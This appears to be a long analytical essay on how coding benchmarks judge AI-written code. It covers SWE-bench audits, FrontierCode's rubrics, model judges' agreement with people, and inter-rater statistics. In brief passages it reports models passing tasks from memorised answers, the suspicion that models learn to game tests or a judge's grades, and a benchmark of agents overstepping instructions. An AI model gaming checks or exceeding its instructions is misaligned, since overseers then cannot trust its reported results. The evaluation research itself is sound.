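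To remove such tasks, OpenAI hired 93 developers with Python experience to screen a random sample of 1,699. The developers first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. They weren't necessarily experts in the projects, but they had time to get to know the code. Three developers looked at each task and rated, from 0 to 3, how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either question.

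The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks. The developers flagged 61.1% for unfair tests and 38.3% for vague issues, and many for both. From the rest, OpenAI chose 500, including as many as possible that would take a developer more than an hour. GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests the screening removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

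The developers who screened the benchmark rated every task for tests that might reject good code, but could report tests that might accept bad code only in a box for other problems. The screening also left a benchmark of unusually clear requests. Epoch AI points out that engineers usually face messier requests, and that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the benchmark's tasks in under an hour.

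### Tests that reject correct code

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed at around 80%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the cause was the models or the tasks. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that o3 hadn't solved consistently, and another team checked every problem they reported. The task counts below are calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

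| Problem | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they insist on details that a correct solution doesn't need | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests too wide: they check for features that the issue doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other problems | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

One narrow test, from the project pylint, imports a function called `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the issue, so a solution that uses a different name fails before the test checks anything. A SymPy task has tests that are too wide. They cover three issues that the human developer fixed in one pull request, but the model receives the description of only one. *The SWE-bench Reliability Crisis* (2026) reports a 13.6% rate of mismatches between pull requests and issues, based on a detection program called PAIChecker.

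The 82 flawed tasks are 16% of the whole benchmark. The true share could be higher, since OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks. OpenAI also has an interest in finding unfair tests, because they give it an excuse for its own model's failures.

The audit also weakens the argument about ranking, because models had seen some of the answers in training. A model that has memorized more of them can score higher without writing better code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had learned the name from the project's release notes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could also reproduce details of some golden patches.

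OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of SWE-bench Pro that *The SWE-bench Reliability Crisis* dates to July 2026. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as likely faulty. A researcher, working from AI agents' investigations of the flagged tasks, judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the 731). Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

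The two counts aren't fully independent, because the engineers could read the automatic analysis after forming a first opinion. The deeper reviews also left out the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, so both counts could be too low. The audit covered tests that were too lenient, as well as strict tests and vague or misleading instructions. The engineers considered lenient tests the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%.

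### Tests that accept wrong code

SWE-bench Verified checks a change by running only the test files that the human developer edited in the original pull request. Wang and colleagues also ran the projects' other tests on 877 passing changes by three agents. They ignored failures that concerned only coding conventions, and ran the tests 20 times on the human developer's patch to exclude flaky ones. Of the changes, 68 (7.8%) broke something that the projects already had a test for. The agents' scores fell by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points, and their order stayed the same.

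They then used their program, PatchDiff, to look for faults that the projects' own tests might miss. PatchDiff prompts a language model to write a test that passes with the golden patch and fails with the agent's change, or the reverse. It keeps a test only if one version passes all 20 runs and the other fails at least once. PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 changes (29.6%).

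A difference isn't necessarily an error, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and four to be correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51 because nobody had specified the behaviour. One of the 51 came from matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, which crashed when a user tried to save a figure to a file. The agent's change and the golden patch both stop the crash. After the file is reloaded, the figure's drawing surface is available with the golden patch but missing with the agent's change, and the issue doesn't cover that.

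Wang and colleagues calculate that about 11% of all passing changes are wrong if only the 22 are wrong. The same calculation gives about 31% if the 51 undecided changes are also wrong. Inspecting more changes wouldn't narrow that range much, because there isn't enough information about what the projects wanted.

### One issue in 27, or 82 tasks in 138

METR's maintainers found that the tests had rejected valid code on only one of 27 issues, while OpenAI found flaws in 82 of 138 tasks from the same benchmark. Both findings can be right because the two groups chose their samples differently and counted different things.

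METR drew its sample from its pilot and a later check rather than at random, and counted a change as valid only if a maintainer would merge it. OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model kept failing, which are the most likely to have unfair tests. It asked whether a correct solution could fail the tests, so a task could count as flawed even if no model had written one.

As a rough estimate, if METR's 27 issues were typical of the benchmark, 16% of them, or about four, had flawed tests. Even if the models solved all four correctly, maintainers would merge only one or two of the changes, because they accept about 37% of the models' working code. This is consistent with the one that METR found. If the issues were more like OpenAI's sample, 16 of them would have flawed tests, and about six changes would be mergeable by the same calculation. METR's result would then make sense only if most of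 the models' changes on those issues also had real faults.

The proportion of failures that are unfair also depends on the model. GPT-4o scored 33.2%, failing about 334 of the 500 tasks, so the 82 flawed tasks could explain at most a quarter of its failures. A model that scores 80.9%, the best result at the time of OpenAI's audit, fails only about 95. Flawed tests could explain most of those failures, though the model may have passed some flawed tasks from memory. Some of the models METR sampled were fairly weak, which would help explain why it found so few unfair rejections.

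The sample of 27 is also very small. Even if it were random, the 95% confidence interval around one in 27 would run from almost zero to 19%. At 19%, about 40 of the 210 failing attempts in METR's main study would have been mergeable. That would narrow the 35-point raw gap between test scores and maintainers' verdicts by only about eight points.

### Better tests, and who decides that a test is wrong

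Supporters of tests can reply that all of these faults belong to particular tests and that better tests would fix them, which is partly true. Running a project's whole test suite is an easy improvement, and tests written specially for a benchmark may be better still. *How Code is Evaluated in Benchmarks* reports that the company Datacurve wrote all 113 tasks of its DeepSWE benchmark from scratch, and that the benchmark's tests have a false positive rate of 0.3% and a false negative rate of 1.1%. These figures are second-hand and depend on whose verdicts the tests were compared against.

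Adding tests automatically is riskier. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 write tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests never ran. It then wrote plausible but wrong solutions, along with tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 changes that had passed the existing tests. But when the researchers inspected all 500 tasks, they had to correct the new tests for 53 of them, because those tests required incidental details of the golden patch. Even after the corrections, those 53 tasks account for 501 of the rejections, almost a quarter of the total.

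It isn't always clear when a test needs repair. In a task from Django, a framework for building websites, the code passes a database password to another program. The golden patch converts the password to text first, and 25 of the agents' changes don't. All 25 pass the original test, which uses a text password, but they crash and fail the new test, which uses a number. Yu and colleagues count them as wrong. But the request, as they summarise it, is only to start the other program in a different way, and a maintainer might reasonably think that anyone who enters a number as a password has made a mistake.

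More tests can't settle that disagreement, because somebody has to decide whether numeric passwords should work. Wu and colleagues note that running more tests covers more behaviour without confirming that the expected results are right. People have made this kind of decision: the developers who screened SWE-bench Verified, the engineers in OpenAI's two audits, and the researchers who inspected individual changes.

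Better tests of behaviour also wouldn't cover most of what maintainers object to. The stricter tests rejected about a fifth of passing changes, while METR's maintainers would have rejected about half, even after adjusting for their inconsistency. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different agents and only some of the same projects. Still, much of the difference probably comes from things like style and documentation, which is why FrontierCode, a 2026 benchmark from the coding company Cognition, combines tests with written criteria.

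Even if people have the last word on whether a test is right, expert judgement isn't necessarily the real standard, because experts make mistakes about tests too. In 2024, three developers looked at each of the 82 flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and none reported a serious problem. On SWE-bench Pro, the engineers and the agent-assisted researcher disagreed about at least 49 of the 286 flagged tasks. OpenAI also relied on test results to choose which SWE-bench Verified tasks to re-examine, picking those that a strong model kept failing.

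Writing a test also gives the expert a narrower question to answer. Two developers may disagree about whether a change to the shop's code is good enough to merge, but still agree that a product without ratings shouldn't appear with zero stars. Once they write that as a test, they can run it on every later model's code without reading the code themselves, and anyone who disagrees can see exactly what they decided.

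## The case for expert criteria applied by a model

Supporters of rubrics want to check style and scope the way tests check behaviour. An expert sets the criteria once, and a model then applies them to any number of changes at almost no cost. Tests still check whatever a computer can determine by running the code, and the model judges the rest.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually thorough attempt to have a model apply expert criteria. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, built the FrontierCode benchmark with more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects. Each of its 150 tasks took a maintainer more than 40 hours, for a total of at least 6,000. At 50 minutes per review, the rate in OpenAI's bug-finding study, reviewers could grade about 7,200 changes in 6,000 hours. Cognition runs each model five times on every task, which produces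 750 changes per model, so the rubrics begin to save expert time at about the tenth model. A company that grades changes continuously during training would reach that point much sooner.

### From a maintainer's standards to a score

For each task, the maintainer lists criteria and marks each one as a blocker or a non-blocker. Blockers are faults that would stop the maintainer from merging the change, such as a wrong result or an edit to files that should have stayed as they were. Non-blockers cover qualities like readability. A change passes if it meets every blocker, and its score is then a weighted total of the criteria it meets. A change that fails even one blocker scores zero. In its simplest form, the rule is

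$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the change fails any blocker,} \\[4pt] \dfrac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $x_i$ is 1 if the change meets it and 0 if it doesn't.

Under the ten-point rubric for the online shop, the `return 0` version would lose three points for breaking the product page and one for the outdated documentation, leaving it with six. If breaking the product page is a blocker, that version scores zero. A change that does everything except update the documentation still scores nine.

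Cognition's graders use six methods:

| Method | Procedure | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Run prepared tests on the changed code | `average([4, 5])` gives 4.5 |
| Command | Run the project's build, style checks or other commands | The style checker finds no errors |
| Reverse-classical | Run the model's own tests on the old code, where they should fail | The new test for an empty list fails on the old function |
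| Adaptive classical | A language model adjusts the tests or the code so that names and wording match, and then the tests run | The tests still work if the model chose a different error message |
| Scope | Check which files changed, how many lines, and sometimes where | Nobody reformatted forty unrelated lines |
| Prompt | A model judge reads the change and applies a written criterion | The documentation explains what happens without ratings |

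Adaptive grading addresses narrow tests like the one in SWE-bench Verified that required the name `get_annotation`. But it lets a language model edit the tests or the program before anything runs, and a careless edit could hide a real fault. The reverse-classical method can also accept a wrong test. A test that requires `average([])` to return 0 fails on the old code, as it should, even if the shop wanted `None`.

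### One warning message

Lu and colleagues illustrate the method with a task from jsonschema, a program written in C++ that prints warnings from many places in its code. The model has to write one function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds the prefix "warning:" and sends the message to standard error, the channel that programs use for diagnostics. Then it has to use that function for every warning in the program. Where a warning runs over several lines, the maintainer wants a single call:

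```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This deletes the old names.\n"
              << "Keep a copy first.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the original ranking, consistently wrote something like this instead:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This deletes the old names.\n";
std::cerr << "Keep a copy first.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text to the same place, so no test of the output can distinguish them. But the second version works only while `LOG_WARNING()` and `std::cerr` write to the same channel. If somebody later sends warnings to a log file, the first line of each message will go to the file and the rest will stay on the screen. The rubric makes this a blocker, so the change scores zero.

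Another maintainer could reasonably block the change, since the task is meant to put all warnings under the control of one function and the model's version only half does that. But the change is still an improvement, and Google tells its reviewers not to hold out for perfection. Some maintainers would leave a comment, or merge the change and fix the extra lines themselves in a few minutes. Like the golden patches that METR's maintainers turned down, it may need only a small repair. FrontierCode gives a change that needs such a repair the same score as an empty file.

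Lu and colleagues don't report a second maintainer's opinion on this criterion. If a third of maintainers would have accepted the change, then Opus 4.8's score of zero depends partly on who wrote the rubric.

### Attempts to fool the rubric, and the 81% claim

Cognition checks each rubric in several ways. The rubric's author first plays a lazy or dishonest programmer and looks for a wrong or unfinished solution that still passes. Then the author writes a valid solution that differs from the official one, and if it fails, the rubric is too rigid. Devin looks for further loopholes. The author also writes four different solutions meant to score at different points between 0 and 100%, to show that the rubric can separate a good solution from a slightly better one. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher review the rubric, and the researchers solve a random subset of the tasks themselves.

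These checks would probably have caught many of the faults in SWE-bench Verified, but they are much less likely to catch an eccentric criterion. The person who wrote the rubric also writes the four solutions and decides what each should score, so a rubric that reproduces an unusual opinion will do well. Cognition calls this step calibration, but it doesn't use verdicts from anyone who hasn't seen the rubric.

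Cognition reports an 81% improvement but describes it in two ways that mean different things. At the top of its post, it says FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-bench Pro. Further down, it says FrontierCode makes 81% fewer misclassifications than "other leading benchmarks", and misclassifications include false negatives. Suppose a benchmark wrongly accepts 10 changes and wrongly rejects another 10. Removing 81% of the false positives leaves about 12 errors, a reduction of about 40%, while removing 81% of all errors leaves about four.

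In both versions, Lu and colleagues count errors by whether a solution is correct, not by whether a maintainer would accept it. So even if the 81% is accurate, it doesn't show that maintainers would merge the code that passes. SWE-bench Pro is also easy to beat on this measure, because OpenAI estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

A direct test would compare the scores with the decisions of maintainers who had no part in writing the rubrics and who reviewed the same changes without seeing the scores. Lu and colleagues report no such test, and Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which describes a harder version released in October, refers back to the June post for grading methods and quality control.

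Cognition could also run the projects' own merged changes through the grader, which would cost very little. In 80% of version 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, up from 60% in the first version. Some of these differences fix real mistakes, and in one case an automated audit found a security hole in the merged code. But if many merged changes would fail a blocker, FrontierCode applies a stricter standard than the projects do, and a maintainer might still accept a failing change.

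Version 2.0 has 43% more blocking criteria, with a new emphasis on what Cognition calls thoroughness. The thoroughness criteria cover things the request doesn't mention but a careful programmer would infer, such as fixing the same bug in a second place. OpenAI's auditors, however, counted tests for unmentioned features as a fault in SWE-bench Verified. Such a requirement is fair if a competent contributor would have thought of it, and an expert has to judge that.

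Cognition has a commercial interest in the results because it sells Devin and ranks its own model, SWE-2, alongside the others. SWE-2 came sixth out of eight in the published comparison for version 2.0, which shows no obvious sign of favouritism. But outsiders can't easily check the grades, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an independent page about the benchmark, takes its scores from Cognition's leaderboard.

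### How closely model judges match people

A rubric preserves an expert's standards only if the model judge applies them as the expert would. Lu and colleagues give no agreement rate for the judge that applies their prompt criteria, so the evidence has to come from other studies.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, collected 150 responses by language models for each of three tasks: translating code into another programming language, writing code from a description, and summarising code in words. Two people scored every response from 1 to 5. The researchers then calculated how well the average of the two scores correlated with the scores from various automatic methods, where 100 is a perfect correlation:

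| Task | Best model judge | Best similarity measure | One person with the other | A third person with the average of two (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 81.32 | 34.23 | 85.86 | 89 |
| Generation | 68.51 | 65.55 | 79.70 | 84 |
| Summarisation | 26.19 | 47.01 | 73.74 | 79 |

Wang, Guo and colleagues describe the results for translation and generation as near-human. However, they compare the judge with the average of two people, which is less noisy than either person's score. If two people correlate at $r$, an equally good third person should correlate with their average at about

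$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{(1+r)/2}},$$

which gives the last column. By that standard the best judge is eight points short for translation and about 15 short for generation. For generation it is also barely ahead of METEOR, a similarity measure that costs almost nothing to run. With 150 responses, the 95% confidence interval around 68.51 runs from about 59 to 76, so that lead could easily be chance. In the judge's favour, the people could see a reference solution and the judge couldn't.

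The task matters because it determines how much the judge has to infer. In translation, the original program shows exactly what the new one should do. The generation tasks involved functions from elsewhere in the project, which the models interpreted poorly. In summarisation, the model judges rewarded length. GPT-4o gave full marks to a step-by-step summary of a function, but the human raters wanted a short description of its purpose and gave the summary 2.75.

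Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, found the opposite, with models judging summaries better than code. Nine people rated 1,163 summaries, three people to each, and GPT-4-turbo's ratings agreed moderately well with theirs. For code, the models judged whether functions were correct, and the researchers checked those judgments against tests. GPT-4-turbo, the best of eight judges, accepted half of the Java functions that failed their tests. In Python it accepted 35% of the failing functions, but it also rejected 54% of those that passed. Its agreement with the tests, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python.

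The two studies don't really contradict each other. Crupi and colleagues asked the judge to find bugs that showed up only when the code was run, whereas in the other study, people reading the code may have missed the same bugs as the judge. For summaries, Crupi and colleagues asked about content, conciseness and clarity separately, so a judge that favored long summaries could still agree with people on content and clarity. They also used a different model, and any of these differences could reverse the order.

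The choice of statistic also matters. Suppose a judge scores every change one point higher than the maintainers do. Their scores correlate perfectly but never match. If a change needs a four to be merged, the judge will accept every change that the maintainers rated three.

*FLOWSTEP* (Huang, Lin and Kashiwa, 2026) measured both correlation and agreement on short scripts that build and test software on GitHub. A word-for-word comparison had marked `pip install mythx-cli` as wrong because the original said `pip3`, though the two often do the same thing. Two of the researchers took 350 scripts that had failed this comparison and labelled each one correct, almost correct or incorrect. Their agreement with each other was 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best of five model judges reached 0.70 against the final labels, and judging all 350 scripts cost between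 \$0.07 and \$1.41 depending on the model.

The rank correlations with the human labels look less impressive, at 0.703 for the best judge's scores and 0.692 for ROUGE, another similarity measure. Huang and colleagues found that most of the judges' errors involved scripts that were almost correct. That is worrying for a judge of mergeability, since many of the models' changes in METR's studies were nearly right but needed some repair.

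### What "6–18% above random" measures

The lowest figures come from *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026), an ICML paper that introduces a tool called TRACE. The researchers tested 13 judges on programmers' choices between two models' responses during code completion, code editing and chat. Each judge evaluated every pair twice, with the order swapped, and the researchers discarded the pairs on which its verdict changed. On the remaining pairs, the best judge agreed with the programmer 68.1% of the time for completions, 67.4% for chat and 56.1% for edits. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time, and the "6–18%" in the paper's summary means percentage points above that.

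Discarding pairs hides many failures. Atla Selene 1, a model trained specifically as a judge, has the top figure for chat, but its accuracy over all pairs is 24.4%. Together, the two figures imply that it gave the same verdict in both orders on about 36% of the pairs. Wang, Guo and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked GPT-4o to compare two translations or call a tie. It gave the same verdict in both orders 13% of the time, less often than random guessing would.

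People found the programmers' choices hard to predict too. The majority verdict of human annotators matched the programmer's choice on 83% of completions, 67% of edits and 70% of chats. Each figure comes from 30 pairs, so the true rate for chats could be anywhere from about 51% to 85%. The programmers were also choosing what suited them at that moment rather than deciding what a project should maintain for years.

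Mittal and colleagues also looked for the reasons behind the disagreements. They had a language model mark which response in each pair was better on criteria such as clarity or error handling. They then used these marks to predict the programmers' choices and each judge's choices, and found significantly different weights for eight criteria. In chat, for example, the judges gave too much credit for explanation and too little for details specific to the user's problem. A rubric could correct some of this by stating how much explanation the expert wants, though the researchers leave that for future work.

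### The judge and its prompt

A model judge can change its verdict on the same code when the wording around it changes. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) had judges choose between a correct and an incorrect answer, and added one of twelve cues to the prompt while leaving the code unchanged. Some cues concerned length or appealed to authority, and others were distractions. One distracting cue cut a GPT-based judge's accuracy at comparing tests from 77.46% to 62.51%. Cues that favoured the correct answer raised accuracy, so a badly designed experiment can also make a judge seem more accurate than it is.

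FrontierCode presumably uses the same prompt for every model's solution to a task, which would limit this problem. But the code itself can also contain cues. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which redundant additions to a program misled judges without changing what the program did. If a company trains a model on a judge's grades, the model may learn to make such additions, much as METR suspects that models have learned to pass tests.

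The human language used in a project matters too. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026) labelled 12,500 generated code comments in English, Dutch, Greek, Polish and Chinese. Model judges agreed with people better than any other automatic method did, but they didn't reliably find errors of language or meaning.

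Most of the judges in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, and the models of late 2026 may be much better. The judges also mostly gave broad opinions, such as which of two responses is better or how good one is from 1 to 5. A FrontierCode criterion can be much narrower, for example whether every multi-line warning uses a single call, which should be easier to judge. The low agreement in TRACE therefore isn't evidence that FrontierCode's judge misapplies its criteria. Cognition could test this by having the maintainers apply their own criteria to a few hundred changes and comparing their answers with the judge's.

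### When a model can take a reviewer's place

No correlation is obviously high enough to justify replacing a person with a model, because people also disagree with each other. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that gives a yes or no answer. At least three people judge the same 50 to 100 examples, and the test checks whether the model agrees with the group about as well as a member of the group does.

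Suppose reviewers A, B and C each accept or reject the same 100 changes. To test the model against A, we check whether the model or A agrees better with B and C on each change. If the two do equally well on 70 changes, the model does better on 12, and A does better on 18, then the model is at least as good as A on 82% of the changes, and A is at least as good as the model on 88%.

A is slightly ahead, but people cost more, so Calderon and colleagues allow the model a margin $\varepsilon$. They suggest 0.2 when it would replace an expert and 0.1 when it would replace an untrained crowd worker. The test statistic is

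$$t = \frac{\bar d - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\bar d$ is A's lead over the model (here 0.06), $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference across changes (about 0.55), and $n$ is the number of changes. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, $t$ is about −2.6 and the model wins against A. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $t$ is about −0.7 and it doesn't. The procedure then repeats the comparison for B and C, with a correction for running several tests, and the model passes if it wins against at least half of the reviewers.

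A model can therefore pass the test while agreeing with the group less well than the person it replaces. The margin allowed is largest for experts because their time costs the most. That may be sensible for someone on a budget, but it's a weak basis for a reference standard. A model also gets no credit for being right when most reviewers are wrong, because the test's ideal judge reproduces the majority verdict.

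Calderon and colleagues applied the test to ten datasets, none of which involved reviewing code changes. At least one model passed on nine of them with some prompting method, but on two of the three datasets labelled by experts, no model passed with plain instructions. A model is less likely to pass when reviewers often disagree, because it is harder to tell whether the model or a given reviewer is closer to the rest of the group.

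The original test requires the same people to judge all the examples, which is awkward for code because maintainers know their own project and not the others. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human verdicts for each example, swaps one for the model's, and checks whether agreement within the panel falls by more than a small margin. About 100 examples are often enough. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 95 if each judge used whichever of five prompts suited it best. The second figure is probably too optimistic, because the best of five results may be partly due to luck. The test still needs at least three human verdicts on every example, but METR's 2026 study had at most two maintainers from any one project.

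In *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?* (2024), Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues tested six models on ten judgements that earlier studies had collected from people. On whether a variable's name fits the value it holds, people agreed with each other at 0.52 on Krippendorff's alpha and with the models at 0.49, so a model could plausibly have been one of the raters.

In another task, raters judged whether two summaries of a function were similar. The researchers had a model replace one person on half of the examples, choosing those on which the model was most confident. Agreement among the raters didn't change significantly, but that doesn't prove that nothing changed, and the other raters were still people.

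Ahmed and colleagues also found that models tended to agree with people on the tasks where they agreed with each other. Researchers can therefore use disagreement between models to rule out unsuitable tasks before hiring anyone. Agreement between models is weaker evidence that a task is suitable, because models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

### What a rubric keeps and what it freezes

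Rubrics work best when an expert knows in advance what matters. The `LOG_WARNING()` criterion came from someone who had thought about how the program might change, and an outside reviewer who had already read hundreds of changes that week could easily miss the issue. Once the criterion is written down, it applies equally to every model, and people who think it too strict can dispute the reason for it. METR's maintainers also gave reasons, but a different maintainer might have given different ones.

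The drawback is that a rubric turns a matter of opinion into a rule. If two out of three maintainers would block a change, a panel returns a split vote, which shows readers that the case was close. A rubric written by one of the two who would block it scores the change zero every time, which looks more reliable than the panel's vote only because it leaves out the disagreement.

Rubrics also go out of date. One written in June 2026 will reflect the standards of that month until somebody pays to revise it, which won't happen often at 40 hours a task.

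The biggest loss is the chance to notice problems that nobody listed, such as the settings buried in GPT-4.1's program or the output limit that spoiled GPT-6 Astra's experiment. The more capable a model is, the more likely it is to produce something the rubric's author didn't foresee. Cognition could add a final criterion asking whether anything else is wrong with the change, but the answer would depend on the model judge's own idea of good code, which has so far been a poor guide to what programmers want.

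## How far reviewers agree, and how many reviewers and examples are needed

The main objection to treating expert review as the standard is that reviewers disagree with one another. If two maintainers give opposite verdicts on the same change, no automatic score can match both. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports an extreme case from astronomy. A non-expert and a professional annotation team labelled the same 90 items and agreed only slightly more often than chance, so there was no human standard for checking the model judges.

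How serious the objection is for code depends on how much reviewers disagree and whether having more people review more changes reduces the disagreement.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose maintainers A and B each review the same 100 changes:

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| A rejects | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

Percentage agreement is the share of changes on which they give the same verdict, here 75%. But they would often agree even if neither of them read the code. If A accepted 40% of changes at random and B accepted 45%, they would both accept 18% and both reject 33%, and so agree 51% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

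$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.75 - 0.51}{1 - 0.51} \approx 0.49,$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The two maintainers achieve about half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. With only 100 changes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.32 to 0.66.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one verdict is rare. Suppose the maintainers both reject 90 of the 100 changes, both accept one and split on the other nine. They agree 91% of the time, but chance alone would give almost 90%, so kappa is only about 0.13. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their instructions, one model judge's kappa with human annotators was 0.85 for one type of violation, but slightly below zero for two types that hardly ever occurred. It's therefore worth publishing the full table of verdicts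 along with kappa.

Kappa also treats every disagreement alike, which is wasteful if reviewers score code from one to five. Krippendorff's alpha allows for the size of a disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between scores for the same output, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement expected if someone shuffled the scores at random among the outputs. With squared distances, scores of 2 and 3 have a disagreement of 1, while scores of 1 and 5 have a disagreement of 16. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI, notes that alpha also works with any number of raters and with missing scores. For the first pair of maintainers, alpha is also 0.49.

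There is no agreed threshold for a good alpha. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) uses Krippendorff's own criteria, under which 0.80 and above is reliable, 0.67 to 0.79 is tentative and anything lower is unreliable. Some software researchers use a looser scale, on which 0.61 counts as "substantial" agreement.

### How much developers agree

How far reviewers agree depends heavily on the question. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (Liu and Böhme, 2026), two PhD students in security read 50 reported security flaws and decided whether each matched a known one. They had the official description and the fix to consult, and they agreed on all 50.

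Other tasks leave more room for opinion. For *DeepRepoQA* (2026), three experts scored answers to questions about code repositories. Crupi and colleagues had people rate code summaries, and Huang and colleagues had two researchers label scripts. The table below compares how far the reviewers agreed in each study.

| Study | Quality judged | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepRepoQA* | Correctness | 0.84 |
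| Huang and colleagues | Correctness | 0.82 |
| Crupi and colleagues | Content | 0.81 (Java), 0.69 (Python) |
| Crupi and colleagues | Fluency and ease of understanding | 0.62 (Java), 0.56 (Python) |
| Crupi and colleagues | Conciseness | 0.58 (Java), 0.57 (Python) |
| *DeepRepoQA* | Clarity | 0.32 |

This pattern is a problem for supporters of expert review, who want experts mainly for qualities that tests can't measure, such as readability. People seem to agree least on these qualities. The low agreement may be partly an artefact of the statistic, though. If nearly all the answers were clear, small differences in score would produce a low alpha, much as kappa falls when one verdict is rare.

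None of these people were maintainers deciding whether to merge a change. METR could have measured agreement between maintainers, since two of its four worked on scikit-learn, but it divided the scikit-learn patches between them at random and reports none that both reviewed. If both had reviewed even 50 of the same patches, METR would have had a rough estimate of how often two maintainers agree. The maintainers' 68% acceptance rate for golden patches is a kind of agreement with their projects' earlier decisions, but it can't be corrected for chance because all of those decisions were acceptances.

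### Why reviewers disagree

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. A tired reviewer overlooks a bug, or rejects a change that they would have accepted the day before. The direct way to measure this is to have the same person review some of the changes again a few weeks later, without telling them that any are repeats.

METR checked whether its maintainers became stricter or more lenient as they grew familiar with an issue, since they reviewed several attempts at each one in separate waves. The acceptance rate rose by an estimated 1.6 percentage points per wave, with a standard error of 3.7. METR correctly concludes that there is no evidence of an effect, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 6 points per wave to a rise of about 9, and either would add up to a large change over four or five waves.

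Unclear instructions also cause disagreement. If nobody tells reviewers whether missing tests count against a change, some will reject it for that reason and others won't. Discussion can expose this kind of disagreement. Huang and colleagues' two annotators discussed the scripts on which they differed and settled all but 18 of the 350, which went to a third researcher. But people also settle arguments by giving in, so researchers should calculate agreement from the verdicts reviewers gave before they talked.

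The remaining disagreement may reflect a real difference in standards. In *DeepRepoQA*, the second and third experts' scores had a rank correlation of 0.92, while the first expert's correlated with theirs at only 0.68 and 0.67. It seems more likely that the first expert consistently valued different things than that they were careless, because GPT-5.4's scores correlated with the first expert's at 0.87, and a model can't predict random slips.

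Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the opposite pattern, with a correlation of 0.66 with the first expert and about 0.92 with each of the others. Either model could therefore look like an excellent or a mediocre judge, depending on which expert's scores were the reference.

Extra reviewers help when disagreement comes from carelessness, and better instructions help when it comes from confusion. But if two out of five maintainers would block a change because they care more about compatibility with old programs, the three-to-two split is the correct result, and a majority label hides it. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* makes the same point about offensive comments, which get the label "toxic" whether the majority is narrow or clear.

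### The uncertainty in METR's baseline

The 68% baseline by which METR divides its maintainer scores comes from 47 golden patches, a random half of those available. The usual 95% confidence interval for a proportion $p$ from $n$ examples is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which gives 68% ± 13 points, or roughly 55% to 81%. A raw score of 34%, which METR adjusts to 50%, would become 42% with a baseline of 81% and 62% with a baseline of 55%.

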